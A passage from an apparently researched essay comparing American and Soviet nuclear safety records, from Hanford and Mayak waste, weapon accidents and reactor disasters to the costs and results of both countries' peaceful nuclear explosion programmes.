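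Hanford's reactors discharged about 110 million curies into the Columbia River, according to the campaign group Columbia Riverkeeper (2026), some forty times what Mayak put into the Techa. Yet the dose reconstruction estimates that somebody who ate a lot of local fish at Richland, just downstream, received only about 15 millisieverts between 1944 and 1992. It left the diets of the river's Native American tribes to a later study. Most of the radioactivity in the Columbia decayed within hours or days, and the enormous river diluted it. The Techa is a small stream, and its pollution included strontium-90 and caesium-137, which stay dangerous for decades.

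Geography explains part of the difference, but decisions about waste explain more. Hanford put its most radioactive liquid into steel tanks under several feet of soil. The tanks now hold about 128 million curies, according to *Hanford Cleanup*, a May 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office. Mayak put its waste into the river and, from 1951, into a small open lake called Karachay, which had accumulated a similar amount, about 120 million curies, by 1990. In 1967 the lake's edges dried out, and the wind spread radioactive dust over an area where 41,500 people lived.

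Hanford's tanks are still a poor way to store its waste. Engineers designed them to last about 25 years, and according to the Washington State Department of Ecology's *Tank waste monitoring and closure*, at least 68 of the 177 have probably leaked and three are leaking now. A Department of Energy statement quoted in King's *DOE Hanford Tanks Leaking Less Than 3 Gallons Per Day* (2013) put past leaks at roughly a million gallons. The Department of Energy expects to spend between $364 billion and $589 billion cleaning up the site, and to work there until 2086.

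Mayak also stored waste in tanks. Some of the instruments that monitored them had failed, and radiation was too strong for anyone to repair them. One tank lost its cooling, and on 29 September 1957 the waste inside, which had dried out and heated up to 350°C, exploded with the force of at least 70 tons of TNT. The explosion threw out about 20 million curies. Nine-tenths fell close by, and the wind carried the rest up to 300 kilometres. The Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority's *The Kyshtym accident, 29th September 1957* (2007) reports that the authorities evacuated 10,700 people, but took 22 months to do it. The Soviet government revealed the details only in 1989. The CIA had received reports of an accident decades earlier and had also kept them secret.

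No Hanford tank has exploded, but that may be partly luck. In 1990 Congress was worried enough to require the Department of Energy to identify the tanks that might release waste if their temperature or pressure rose.

Workers at Mayak, the Soviet plutonium plant, received much higher radiation doses than workers at Hanford, its American counterpart. In 1949 the average dose at Mayak's first reactor was 936 millisieverts, and in each of the next two years over 30 percent of the workers received more than 1,000. The average Hanford worker received less than 50 over a whole career. Prisoners did much of the work at Mayak, including technical procedures, according to a report for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

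*Nuclear Contamination from Weapons Complexes in the Former Soviet Union* (Bradley, Frank and Mikerin, 1996) concluded that the Soviet weapons complex as a whole had also discharged far more radioactivity than the American one. Mikerin worked for the Russian atomic energy ministry, so this was not only an American conclusion. *Releases of Radionuclides to Surface Waters at Krasnoyarsk-26 and Tomsk-7* (Waters, Compton and colleagues, 1999) cites an estimate of 1.7 billion curies for the three Soviet plutonium sites, but this includes waste pumped deep underground, which has reached far fewer people than the waste in the Techa River did.

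The two countries were much closer in weapons testing. Each set off over 200 nuclear explosions in the open air. The US National Cancer Institute estimated in 1997 that the Nevada tests alone released about 150 million curies of iodine-131, roughly 200 times as much as Hanford did. Americans far from any plutonium plant drank milk contaminated with it, and their government did not warn them.

### The size of the arsenals

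The American figures below come from declassified government totals. The Soviet ones are estimates by the analysts Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 300 | 5 |
| 1960 | 18,600 | 1,600 |
| 1967 (American peak) | 31,300 | 8,300 |
| 1978 | 24,000 | 25,000 |
| 1986 (Soviet peak) | 23,000 | 40,000 |

The United States began the race and ran far ahead for twenty years, so the Soviet build-up until the late 1970s can fairly be described as catching up. That explanation is weaker for the next eight years, when the Soviet stockpile kept growing although the American one was no longer rising. The American total fell because the Army retired thousands of small battlefield weapons, while the number of warheads on long-range missiles went up. This could have given the Soviet Union a reason to keep building, but it doesn't explain why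 it needed 40,000 warheads to deter a rival with 23,000. The figures fit Thompson's view that an arms race could continue without the profit motive.

### Weapon accidents and false alarms

The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. One went through most of its arming sequence on the way down, and a government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. In 1966 another bomber collided with a refuelling aircraft over Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosives in two of its bombs went off and scattered plutonium over farmland.

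Unlike the United States, the Soviet Union never published a list of its nuclear weapons accidents. Outsiders know of some cases, mostly submarines that sank with nuclear missiles on board, such as the K-219 in the Atlantic in 1986. A simple count of known accidents would make the United States look more dangerous because it was more open about them.

Even so, the Soviet Union may really have had fewer accidents with bombs. American bombers flew round-the-clock patrols with hydrogen bombs until 1968, when one crashed in Greenland, and Soviet bombers are not known to have flown such patrols. In the early decades Soviet leaders also stored many warheads away from their aircraft and missiles, partly because they did not trust their officers. This made an accident or an unauthorised launch less likely. A capitalist country could also be cautious, as Britain was in keeping its nuclear bombers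 on alert on the ground rather than in the air.

Both countries also came close to acting on false warnings of an attack. On 9 November 1979 computers at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile strike. Fighters took off and missile crews went on higher alert before officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed nothing. Data from a training exercise had got into the live system. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He could not be sure, but he reasoned that the Americans would hardly begin a war with only five missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches.

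The Soviet alarm came at a worse time. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, and the Soviet leadership feared a surprise attack. Petrov also had less information than the Americans, who could compare several working sensors. But in both incidents a machine failed and somebody had to decide within minutes not to believe the warning. Perrow thought a rigid chain of command would discourage this sort of judgement.

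The American and Soviet false alarms had very different aftermaths. American newspapers reported the 1979 alarm within days, congressional auditors investigated, and the military moved its software testing to a separate site, though a faulty computer chip still caused more false alarms the following June. The Soviet public heard nothing about Petrov until the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

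### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a privately owned power station in Pennsylvania, and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments and turned down the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted, but nearly all the radioactive material stayed inside the containment, a thick building of steel and concrete. Only about 15 curies of iodine-131 escaped. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the two million people living nearby received an average dose of about 0.01 millisieverts above the natural background.

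On 26 April 1986 operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were running a test at low power with important safety systems switched off. In this type of reactor the chain reaction sped up when the cooling water boiled. The control rods, which should have stopped it, had graphite tips that briefly sped it up when many rods went in at once. The reactor blew apart, and it had no containment building like the one at Three Mile Island. It released about 48 million curies of iodine-131, roughly three million times as much as the American accident had. Thirty people died within months, the authorities evacuated about 116,000 that year, and UN agencies estimated in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people would eventually die of cancers caused by the radiation. Thousands who had been exposed as children developed thyroid cancer, which is usually treatable.

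In both countries people had seen warning signs and failed to pass them on. The kind of valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island had also stuck open at an Ohio power station in 1977, where operators made the same mistake, but the manufacturer did not alert the Three Mile Island staff. Soviet engineers learned from an accident near Leningrad in 1975 and tests in Lithuania in 1983 that reactors of the Chernobyl type could behave dangerously, but the designers did not properly inform the operators. In its 1992 report, an international safety group put much more blame on the design and the lack of a safety culture in Soviet nuclear power than it had in 1986. Official secrecy played a larger part in the Soviet failure, while the American one was closer to carelessness.

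The difference in harm comes mostly from the design of the reactors, and publicly owned reactors need not be badly designed. In the 1970s a state-owned Finnish company bought two Soviet reactors of another type, added containment buildings and Western control systems, and has run them without a serious accident. The early American reactors at Hanford used graphite and water, as Chernobyl did, and had no containment buildings. The US government required private electricity companies to build containments but did not apply the same rule to its own weapons plants.

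### How much ownership explains

Within the United States, private reactors with an outside regulator were better protected than state reactors whose owners supervised themselves. This is better evidence for outside regulation than for private ownership, since private owners have often lobbied to weaken the rules, as Perrow complained. Hanford came under similar outside control only in 1989, when the Department of Energy signed a binding clean-up agreement with the Environmental Protection Agency and Washington State.

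Changes within each country are better evidence than the contrast between the two countries, because more of the background stays the same. Hanford's iodine releases fell steeply after 1945 as its operators changed their procedures and, from 1948, added filters, even though the government owned the plant throughout. The Soviet Union became much more open about its accidents in the late 1980s, while the state still owned nearly all its industry. In April 1993 a tank of radioactive liquid exploded at Tomsk-7, a Siberian plutonium plant that Russia had inherited. The end of communism had not made the equipment safe, but this time the public heard about the explosion almost at once.

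Ownership had some relevance in the Soviet case. The same state owned the factories, employed the inspectors and controlled the courts and newspapers, so a villager on the Techa had nobody to appeal to. People downwind of Hanford could eventually sue, and reporters could demand documents. But Soviet villagers lacked recourse because one party controlled every institution, and a country can own its nuclear industry without one-party rule, as France and Britain did.

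Democratic governments can be secretive too. Less than two weeks after the explosion at Mayak, a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs caught fire at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England. The British government banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres around it, a faster and more open response than the Soviet one. But Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full report on the causes, fearing that it would damage nuclear cooperation with the United States, and it stayed secret for thirty years. France tested its bombs in Polynesia, far from its own voters, and for decades told the islanders that the tests were harmless. IPPNW (1991), an international physicians' group, examined the damage to the reef at Moruroa and the risk of radioactive leaks from it.

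Capitalist and communist countries have each built both very large and much smaller arsenals, which weakens any simple link between economic system and arsenal size. The United States had 31,000 warheads at its peak, while Britain and France never had much more than 500 each. The Soviet Union had 40,000 at its peak, while China kept only a few hundred for decades. China has built up its arsenal most quickly in recent years, long after it brought back private business. Rivalry between superpowers seems to explain the largest arsenals better than who owned the factories.

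### South Africa

A state can also give up its weapons without changing its economic system. South Africa secretly built six atomic bombs between the late 1970s and the late 1980s. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme soon after taking office in 1989, engineers dismantled the bombs, and the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. De Klerk revealed the programme to parliament in 1993, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency then checked the records and the uranium. South Africa had a market economy before, during and after the programme.

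South Africa's nuclear disarmament was an easier case than most. The war in neighbouring Angola was ending, the Soviet Union was no longer a threat, and no hostile neighbour had a bomb. The government also wanted to end the country's isolation, and many historians think it did not want to leave the weapons to the incoming black majority government. The case shows that disarmament is possible when a government no longer sees a use for its weapons, but it offers little guidance on how to persuade a government that still does.

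### What would settle the question

The American and Soviet records differ in many ways besides ownership. The Soviet Union was poorer, had just lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, was a dictatorship, and was trying to catch up with a rival that had already used the bomb. Two main cases are too few to separate the effects of these differences. The cases are also not independent, because each country armed itself against the other and the Soviet Union copied American designs. If either had been the only nuclear state, it might have built far fewer weapons and taken fewer risks to build them quickly.

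The record at Mayak alone counts against the strong claim that common ownership makes nuclear technology safe. The evidence counts less clearly against the weaker claim that a democratic socialist state, with a free press and independent inspectors, would be safer than a capitalist one, because no nuclear-armed country has been like that. Britain and France came closest, but they had only state ownership of the nuclear industry within a market economy.

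The Russian archives could show how many Soviet weapons accidents and false alarms there were, which would let researchers compare rates, such as accidents per thousand warheads per year, rather than lists of known cases. Scientists also need to reconstruct the radiation doses near Tomsk-7 and its sister plant at Krasnoyarsk-26, as they did for Hanford. For reactors, the most useful comparison would be between plants of the same design under different owners and regulators, as with the Soviet-designed reactors in Finland. Even with complete records, researchers could not calculate the probability of a nuclear war under each system, because neither country started one. They could learn only how often each came close and how it behaved when it did.

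## What peaceful nuclear explosions achieved and cost

Defenders of the neutrality thesis cite craters and gas wells as good uses of nuclear explosives, so it matters what those uses were worth. Between 1961 and 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union set off about 150 nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, more than four in five of them Soviet.

### How a buried explosion breaks rock

An underground nuclear explosion turns the rock around it to gas almost instantly. The hot gas pushes outwards and leaves a roughly spherical cavity lined with molten rock, while the shock wave crushes and cracks the rock for some distance beyond. The later effects depend mostly on how deep the explosive was buried relative to its yield.

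When a nuclear explosive goes off near the surface, the ground above it swells into a dome, the gas breaks through and the rock flies out. Some of the rock falls back into the hole and the rest forms a raised lip. If the explosive is too shallow, much of the energy escapes into the air, and if it is too deep, the dome sinks back. Samuel Glasstone and Philip Dolan's handbook *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* gives the best depth for making a crater in hard, wet rock as about 40 × *W*^0.3 metres, where *W* is the yield in kilotons. That is 40 metres for 1 kiloton and about 160 metres for 100. To keep a 100-kiloton explosion wholly underground, engineers have to bury it about 600 metres deep.

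A deep explosion leaves a closed cavity, which can last for years in salt. In most other rock, the roof soon falls in and the collapse spreads upwards, leaving a tall "chimney" of rubble.

Most of the radioactive material ends up in the molten rock, which runs to the bottom of the cavity and sets. But krypton-85, xenon-133 and much of the tritium are gases, which stay underground only if no crack or badly plugged shaft lets them out. Digging a crater always releases some radioactivity, because the escaping gas helps to throw the rock out. *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (Nordyke, 2000) gives measurements for two Soviet craters. A 140-kiloton explosion released about 20 percent of its radioactive products into the air, and a 1.1-kiloton one, buried slightly deeper for its size, released 3.5 percent.

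### Chariot, Gnome and Sedan

The American programme grew out of the Suez crisis of 1956. Physicists at Livermore, a weapons laboratory in California, calculated that 520 nuclear explosions could cut a rival canal through Israel's Negev desert, according to Distillations' *We’re Going to Work Miracles* (2024). Nobody tried it, but in 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the country's nuclear weapons work, set up Project Plowshare. Its loudest promoter, the Livermore physicist Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, told Alaskans in 1959, "If your mountain is not in the right place, just drop us a card."

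Edward Teller went to Alaska to promote Project Chariot, a plan to blast a harbour at Cape Thompson, on the north-west coast, with explosions totalling 2.4 megatons. The Inupiat of Point Hope, a village 48 kilometres away, hunted caribou there, though Plowshare's planners called the place a wasteland. The villagers had no use for a harbour that would be frozen for nine months of the year. They also knew that the 1954 hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll had spread fallout over inhabited islands.

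Opponents persuaded the AEC to pay biologists to study the area first. The biologists found that local people already carried unusually high levels of radioactivity, although nobody had exploded a nuclear device nearby. Lichen had absorbed fallout from distant tests, caribou had eaten the lichen, and the Inupiat had eaten the caribou. According to Pell's *“Peaceful” nuclear explosives?* (2023), many people regard the resulting 1,200 pages of work as the first environmental impact statement. The AEC shelved the harbour project in 1962. It had already brought radioactive material to the site for a five-day tracer experiment, which the U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare and Vela Uniform* describes. The government later had to remove the material.

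The first Plowshare explosion was Gnome, near Carlsbad, New Mexico, in December 1961. Engineers wanted to know whether a 3-kiloton explosion in a salt bed would trap heat that a power station could use. They put the device at the end of a hooked tunnel, which the blast was supposed to seal. But the salt contained more water than they had allowed for. The water flashed into steam, and within minutes radioactive vapour poured out of the shaft in front of several hundred guests. Officials closed the road and washed the guests' cars.

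In July 1962, the Sedan test used a 104-kiloton explosive buried 194 metres under the Nevada desert to dig a crater 100 metres deep and 390 metres across, as its designers intended. It moved 12 million tons of earth, according to *The Nuclear Testing Program*, a chapter of an American report on underground testing. That is about 115 tons of earth for every ton of TNT equivalent. Dust from the explosion also carried detectable radioactivity as far as South Dakota and Illinois. Iodine-131 was found in milk in Utah, where state officials threatened to take contaminated food off the market and bill the AEC.

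### The second Panama Canal

To reduce the kind of fallout Sedan had produced, Livermore developed an explosive that took nearly all its energy from fusion, which leaves no fission products, and very little from the fission explosion that sets it off. After nine tests between 1963 and 1970, the laboratory had a design that, when digging a crater, would release no more fission products into the air than a 20-ton fission explosion would make. However, fusion also releases many neutrons, which make the surrounding soil and metal radioactive.

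The designers had in mind a sea-level canal across Central America, which would need no locks, and in 1964 Congress voted $17.5 million to study a route. Engineers thought the Panama route would take about 250 explosions with a combined yield of 120 megatons. Even if each explosion released only the fission products of a 20-ton blast into the air, the total would equal what a 5-kiloton bomb produces, a third of the Hiroshima bomb's output. *The Nuclear Testing Program* reports that planners expected to evacuate 16,000 square kilometres during the work and for several months afterwards, and according to Pell, up to 30,000 people might have had to leave.

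Tests and weather in Nevada made these forecasts look optimistic. In 1965 a small explosion called Palanquin unexpectedly made a crater, and its cloud nearly drifted into Canada. Schooner, a 30-kiloton shot in December 1968, spread radioactivity beyond the test site, and the government approved no more cratering explosions afterward.

In its 1970 report, the canal commission warned against basing canal policy on the expectation that nuclear digging would be available, and found that traffic would not outgrow the existing canal until 1995. Pell emphasises the warning, while Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Plowshare Program* puts more weight on the traffic finding. Either would probably have been enough to end the plan for a nuclear-dug canal. Panama had also never agreed to the explosions.

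### Gas that nobody could sell

Plowshare was more successful with natural gas, at least below ground. Some gas lies in "tight" rock, whose pores are so poorly connected that the gas hardly flows towards a well. A deep explosion makes a chimney of rubble surrounded by cracked rock, and gas seeps into it from a much larger area. A 1967 study estimated that the method could add at least 18 years to the national gas supply.

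| Test | Date and place | Explosive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gasbuggy | December 1967, New Mexico | 29 kilotons, 1,290 metres deep | Gas flow rose six to eight times |
| Rulison | September 1969, Colorado | 40 kilotons, 2,570 metres deep | Nearly 6 million cubic metres of gas in a month |
| Rio Blanco | May 1973, Colorado | Three of 33 kilotons each, one above another | Three separate cavities instead of one, and no gas in the top one |

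None of the three explosions vented, but the gas was radioactive, mainly because of tritium, a form of hydrogen. Natural gas is mostly methane, which has one carbon atom joined to four hydrogen atoms, and tritium can replace one of those hydrogen atoms. Methane containing tritium burns like any other methane, and ordinary filters can't remove it.

The amount of tritium in the gas fell with each test as designers learned to build explosives that made less of it. Nordyke gives initial levels of 0.7 microcuries per litre of gas for Gasbuggy and under 0.03 for Rio Blanco. He cites an estimate that cooking in an unventilated kitchen on gas with 0.01 microcuries per litre would give a person 0.013 millisieverts a year. At that rate, undiluted Gasbuggy gas would have given about 0.9 millisieverts a year, perhaps a third of the natural dose, and Rio Blanco gas about 0.04. Diluting the gas in an ordinary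 pipeline would have made both doses much smaller.

Still, nobody sold any of the gas. Pell says the AEC would not let Austral Oil, the company behind Rulison, sell its gas. Distillations says officials declared the gas safe, but the public would not accept it. Rio Blanco's gas also contained strontium-90, which is more dangerous than tritium.

The gas programme's finances were so poor that the tritium seems almost irrelevant. Rulison cost nearly $11 million, and a National Science Foundation study valued its gas at $1.5 million at most. The Nevada National Security Site puts total spending on the gas programme at about $82 million by 1974, and says that selling all the recoverable gas over 25 years would have earned back only 15 to 40 percent of it. Experiments cost more than routine work, but a routine programme would have needed hundreds of wells over several decades, each with its own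 nuclear explosive.

An older method, hydraulic fracturing, eventually worked. Engineers pump water and sand into a well at high pressure. The water cracks the rock and the sand holds the cracks open. Oil companies had used the method since the late 1940s, but in 1967 it was too weak for the tightest rock, so interest in a stronger one was reasonable. Bigger treatments and horizontal drilling later released large amounts of gas from such rock, including in the same part of Colorado as Rulison. Fracturing has polluted water and set off small earthquakes, but it does not contaminate the gas with radioactive fission products.

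### The Soviet programme

In 1949 Vyshinsky boasted about moving mountains and rivers, and Soviet engineers later attempted something close to that. The Soviet government then opposed the idea, and in 1958 its chief delegate at a Geneva conference called Plowshare a cover for weapons tests. By 1965 the Soviet Union had its own programme, "Nuclear Explosions for the National Economy", which became several times larger than the American one.

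Nordyke, who wrote the fullest account of the Soviet program in English, counts 122 explosions for 13 applications between 1965 and 1988. Other lists give 124, and the total depends on what counts as a peaceful explosion. Nordyke leaves out tests of new devices at weapons sites and a July 1982 tremor that some Russian geophysicists list as an oil-related nuclear explosion but the atomic energy ministry does not.

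Nordyke doubts that some of the explosions he includes were peaceful. Newspapers reported that three explosions near the Caspian Sea, officially for making reservoirs, were really a search for a place to test megaton bombs, and he thinks this fits the history of Soviet testing. He suspects that several large explosions in salt at Azgir were weapons tests. If he is right, the Soviet delegate's accusation was true of the later Soviet programme.

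Only ten of the 122 explosions were for digging. The first, in January 1965, was the 140-kiloton explosion that released a fifth of its radioactivity. It made a crater 408 metres wide in the dry bed of the Chagan river in Kazakhstan, and the crater's lip dammed the spring floods, forming a lake. The minister in charge, Efim Slavsky, was reportedly the first to swim in it, and local people have watered cattle there ever since. Days after the explosion, radiation on the lip was 200 to 300 millisieverts an hour, enough to cause radiation sickness within a working day. It had fallen ten-thousandfold by the 1990s, but someone who camped on the lip for four days would still have received about a year's natural dose. Japan and the United States detected debris from the explosion over Japan. Soviet planners discussed building fifty more such reservoirs but built none.

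The most ambitious plan was a canal to carry water from the Pechora, which flows to the Arctic, into the Volga basin and the shrinking Caspian Sea. Several hundred nuclear explosives would have dug the middle 65 kilometres, supposedly for a half or a third of the usual cost. On 23 March 1971, in the Taiga test, engineers tried the method in wet, sandy ground with three 15-kiloton explosions. The trench was 700 metres long and 340 wide, but its sides slid in until it was only 10 to 15 metres deep. The United States and Sweden detected the radioactivity and protested. Bunk's *How a Soviet A-Bomb Test Led the U.S. Into Climate Science* traces a Pentagon programme of climate research to this test, because officials feared that diverting Arctic rivers might affect the weather. Soviet scientists eventually raised similar worries, and the government had largely dropped its river diversions by the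 mid-1980s.

### Wells, caverns and echoes

Most Soviet explosions took place deep underground, and those used to seal runaway gas wells were very successful. In December 1963 drillers lost control of a gas well at Urtabulak, in Uzbekistan. It burned for almost three years and wasted 12 million cubic metres of gas a day, enough to supply a city the size of Leningrad. Engineers drilled a slanting hole that passed within about 35 metres of the well, 1,500 metres down in a bed of clay, and set off a 30-kiloton nuclear device there. The explosion squeezed the well shut, and the flame went out 23 seconds later.

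The same method closed three more wells. At the fifth, near the Arctic coast in 1981, a 37.6-kiloton explosion failed, probably because the engineers did not know the well's location accurately enough. Engineers usually stop a runaway well by drilling a relief well, a second hole that meets the first, and pumping in heavy mud or cement. Nordyke thinks American companies might have closed all four wells this way. But at Urtabulak, the explosion closed a well that Soviet crews had failed for years to close by other methods.

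Soviet engineers set off 25 nuclear explosions to make underground storage caverns, mostly in salt. Gas condensate, a liquid fuel that comes up with natural gas, contained so much hydrogen sulphide in some Soviet fields that it corroded steel tanks. Two caverns near Orenburg held condensate from 1974 until 1993. At Astrakhan, where 15 explosions made cavities between 1980 and 1984, engineers filled seven with condensate and left six empty in reserve. With no liquid inside to resist the pressure, the salt closed in, and some cavities lost up to 40 percent of their volume. Five of the six then filled with water, which dissolves salt and picks up the radioactive material in it.

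A well-known alternative to blasting caverns is to pump fresh water into salt and draw out the brine, which is slow but leaves nothing radioactive. In the 1960s the American company Columbia Gas also proposed using a nuclear explosion to create a storage chamber in a Pennsylvania state forest. A local newspaper reported that the project, called Ketch, would employ two to four men if successful. Opponents collected 4,600 signatures, and the company withdrew in 1968.

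The most frequent use was seismic sounding, with 39 explosions. Geologists laid out hundreds of portable seismometers along lines up to 4,000 kilometres long and recorded how the shock waves bent and reflected as they travelled through the Earth. Chemical explosions had shown the structure down to 30 or 40 kilometres, while nuclear ones reached 200 or 300. The ministry says that the data confirmed about twenty deposits of gas and condensate in Siberia. Geologists could have looked for gas with much weaker sources, since gas fields lie within a few kilometres of the surface. The deeper measurements were mainly of scientific interest, and only large earthquakes, which cannot be scheduled, could match nuclear explosions for making them.

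The worst known leak from a deep Soviet explosion came from a sounding at Kraton-3, in Siberia, in August 1978, when the permafrost around the shaft melted and the plug gave way. Steam and radioactive gas blew out, and the cloud left measurable radioactivity for over 150 kilometres, mostly across empty forest and tundra. Twelve years later, radiation five kilometres from the site was still about ten times the natural level. Nordyke counts five deep explosions that leaked at once and 26 sites where gas escaped at some point, usually when workers drilled back in.

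### Nordyke and his critics

Nordyke had worked on Plowshare and later directed an arms control centre at Livermore. He got most of his Soviet figures from a book edited by Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister for atomic energy. Both men therefore had a professional interest in the subject, and Nordyke's account sometimes reads like the ministry's own, with many sites described as being at "background levels".

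But Nordyke also reports objections, the strongest of which concerns the Grifon oilfield near Perm. Two explosions there in 1969 raised production by 50 to 60 percent, according to the ministry. Alexander Yanshin, a geologist who chaired the Russian Academy of Sciences' council on the biosphere, wrote in 1994 that caesium-137 and strontium-90 had begun to appear in nearby wells by 1978. He said that within another ten years the contamination had reached 65 production wells and threatened a reservoir on the Kama river. The ministry says the oil contains only traces of radioactivity, like the oil from a cleaner field, but admits that refineries in the region will not take it.

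The two sides also disagree about Astrakhan. The ministry says no radioactive brine has reached the surface from the flooded caverns, but Yanshin reports radioactive springs. The biologist Alexei Yablokov, who had advised President Boris Yeltsin on the environment, went further in a 2003 book whose title calls the programme's safety and effectiveness a myth.

Outsiders can check some of this. Foreign seismographs recorded most of the explosions, and Nordyke found that their readings matched the ministry's published yields to within a factor of about two and a half. Foreign aircraft could also sample debris that crossed a border. But nobody abroad could measure a leak into groundwater, and the official record of reporting leaks is poor. After Chagan, the Soviet government told Washington that the amount of debris in the air was insignificant, although a fifth of the radioactive products had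 escaped. Yanshin's claims about Perm therefore deserve more weight than the ministry's denials, at least until someone independent publishes test results from the wells.

The claims of success also need care. Nordyke calls the Soviet data "quite favorable" but adds that Russia has released only a small fraction of them, and a ministry that chooses which results to publish will tend to choose the good ones. The oil figures compare output after the explosions with forecasts made beforehand, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with similar wells that had no explosion. At the Neva gas field in Siberia, though, the change was too large to explain away, with one well going from at most 5,000 cubic metres of gas a day to 100,000.

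### What worked, and what else would have done

| Use | American result | Soviet result | Non-nuclear alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canals, harbours and reservoirs | Craters at the Nevada test site, no project built | One reservoir in use, canal abandoned | Earth-moving machines, chemical explosives |
| Freeing gas from tight rock | Flow rose, no gas sold | Large gains at one field | Hydraulic fracturing |
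| Raising oil output | No nuclear test | Gains of 40 to 80 percent by ministry figures, serious contamination at one field | Water injection, hydraulic fracturing |
| Storing fuel | Proposal withdrawn | Caverns in use for years, several flooded | Caverns dissolved out of salt |
| Closing runaway gas wells | No attempt | Four of five closed | Relief wells |
| Deep seismic sounding | No civilian programme | Pictures down to 200 or 300 kilometres | Chemical explosives, to a shallower depth |
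| Burying toxic waste | No attempt | Two sites took over 23 million cubic metres | Treatment, ordinary injection wells |

Both countries also tried to use the dense burst of neutrons from an explosion to make very heavy elements for research. American explosions produced far more atoms of some elements than any other method had, but scientists recovered only traces of them from the solidified rock. Their main goal was to make the unusually stable elements that theory predicted around atomic number 114, but they never did. Researchers later made element 114 with a particle accelerator.

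Near the city of Sterlitamak, two 10-kiloton explosions 2,000 metres down created waste wells with enough broken rock to hold sludge from a soda factory and an oil refinery that would have clogged a normal well. Nordyke finds it curious that nobody repeated this apparent success. One possible reason is that an injection well only moves the waste, and the explosion adds radioactive material. Treating the waste at the factory would have been better, but Soviet factories had few treatment plants.

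Nuclear explosives worked best on huge, deep and rare jobs, such as putting out a burning well after all other methods had failed, and worst on routine ones. But only routine use could have paid for a programme. Nordyke credits James Schlesinger, who became head of the AEC in 1971, with seeing that the explosions would matter to the economy only if there were a great many of them, and that every site would need monitoring. Russia now has more than a hundred sites where radioactive debris lies deep underground and nobody can safely drill without supervision. The United States still monitors its three gas sites.

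Distillations puts the total cost of Plowshare at $700 million. No comparable figure exists for the Soviet programme. The ministry valued the gain at Neva at 100 million roubles in 1980, but planners set Soviet prices, so this figure is weak evidence of whether the explosions were worth their cost.

### Why the programmes ended

Plowshare failed for economic and diplomatic reasons as well as the public opposition that people often blame. That opposition was intense by the 1970s. At a 1976 conference, a government official called public feeling "downright hostile", but also said that nuclear fracturing was not commercially attractive. Nuclear gas would have lost money even with public support, since the 15 to 40 percent estimate already assumes that customers would buy it. Digging depended more on politics. The 1963 test ban forbade explosions that spread debris across borders, and digging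 a Panama canal could hardly have avoided this. Protesters helped to stop both kinds of project sooner than economics and diplomacy alone would have. Congress's interest had also faded, and the programme formally closed in 1977.

Ordinary people in the Soviet Union could not object to explosions they did not know about. In September 1979 engineers set off a small nuclear device in a Ukrainian coal mine to release dangerous gas, without telling the residents of the town above. Once newspapers could report on the sites, from the late 1980s, public feeling in Russia turned out to be much like that in Colorado. The programme ended with an arms control decision when Mikhail Gorbachev suspended all nuclear testing in 1989, a year after the last peaceful explosion. By then planners had given up several of the uses, and the programme was useful mainly to geologists. The last digging explosion was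 in 1974, and the last storage cavern was made in 1984.

The different endings of the American and Soviet programs bear on the argument about economic systems. American companies paid for 85 to 90 percent of two of the gas tests and stopped when they saw no profit in them. Soviet ministries had no such reason to stop, and they could keep the leaks secret. The profit motive restrained a nuclear technology here only because the gas was worth so little, and the same companies would have continued if Rulison had been profitable.

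### Newer proposals

People have continued to propose peaceful nuclear explosions. In 1991 scientists from the Soviet weapons laboratory at Arzamas helped set up a private company, Chetek, which offered to destroy Russia's chemical weapons by packing them around nuclear explosives in Arctic tunnels. It said one or two blasts of 150 kilotons could dispose of about 50,000 tons. If the explosive had fizzled, it could have scattered the nerve agents instead. The government never approved a trial, and the company had disappeared by the end of 1993. When the Deepwater Horizon oil well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, some commentators recommended sealing it with a nuclear explosion, as at Urtabulak, but the American government ruled this out and BP used cement and a relief well.

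The most ambitious proposal, made by Haverly (2025) in *Nuclear Explosions for Large Scale Carbon Sequestration*, is to use a nuclear explosion against climate change. Basalt reacts slowly with carbon dioxide and locks it away, and powdered basalt does so faster because more of its surface is exposed. Grinding enough basalt takes enormous amounts of energy, so Haverly, then at the Rochester Institute of Technology, proposed crushing it with one gigantic nuclear explosive buried 3 to 5 kilometres under the seabed of the Southern Ocean.

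Thirty years of emissions at 36 billion tons a year come to 1.08 trillion tons of carbon dioxide. At 0.28 tons absorbed per ton of basalt, that needs 3.86 trillion tons of rock. Haverly takes the energy a mill would use to grind it, assumes that a blast does the same work with 90 percent efficiency, and arrives at 81 gigatons. That is about 1,600 times the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961. Haverly estimates the price at around $10 billion and admits that the explosion would break the treaties on testing and proliferation, but hopes governments would make an exception.

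A scornful blog post on Lawyers, Guns & Money, *a very bad preprint with a very bad idea* (2025), complained that Haverly gave no evidence for most of his important assertions, including that deep burial would make such a blast safe. The history of the earlier programmes supports the complaint. Explosions produce rubble of every size rather than the even powder that comes from a mill. When Soviet miners used a nuclear explosion to break phosphate ore on the Kola peninsula, they still had to blast the biggest blocks again with ordinary explosives.

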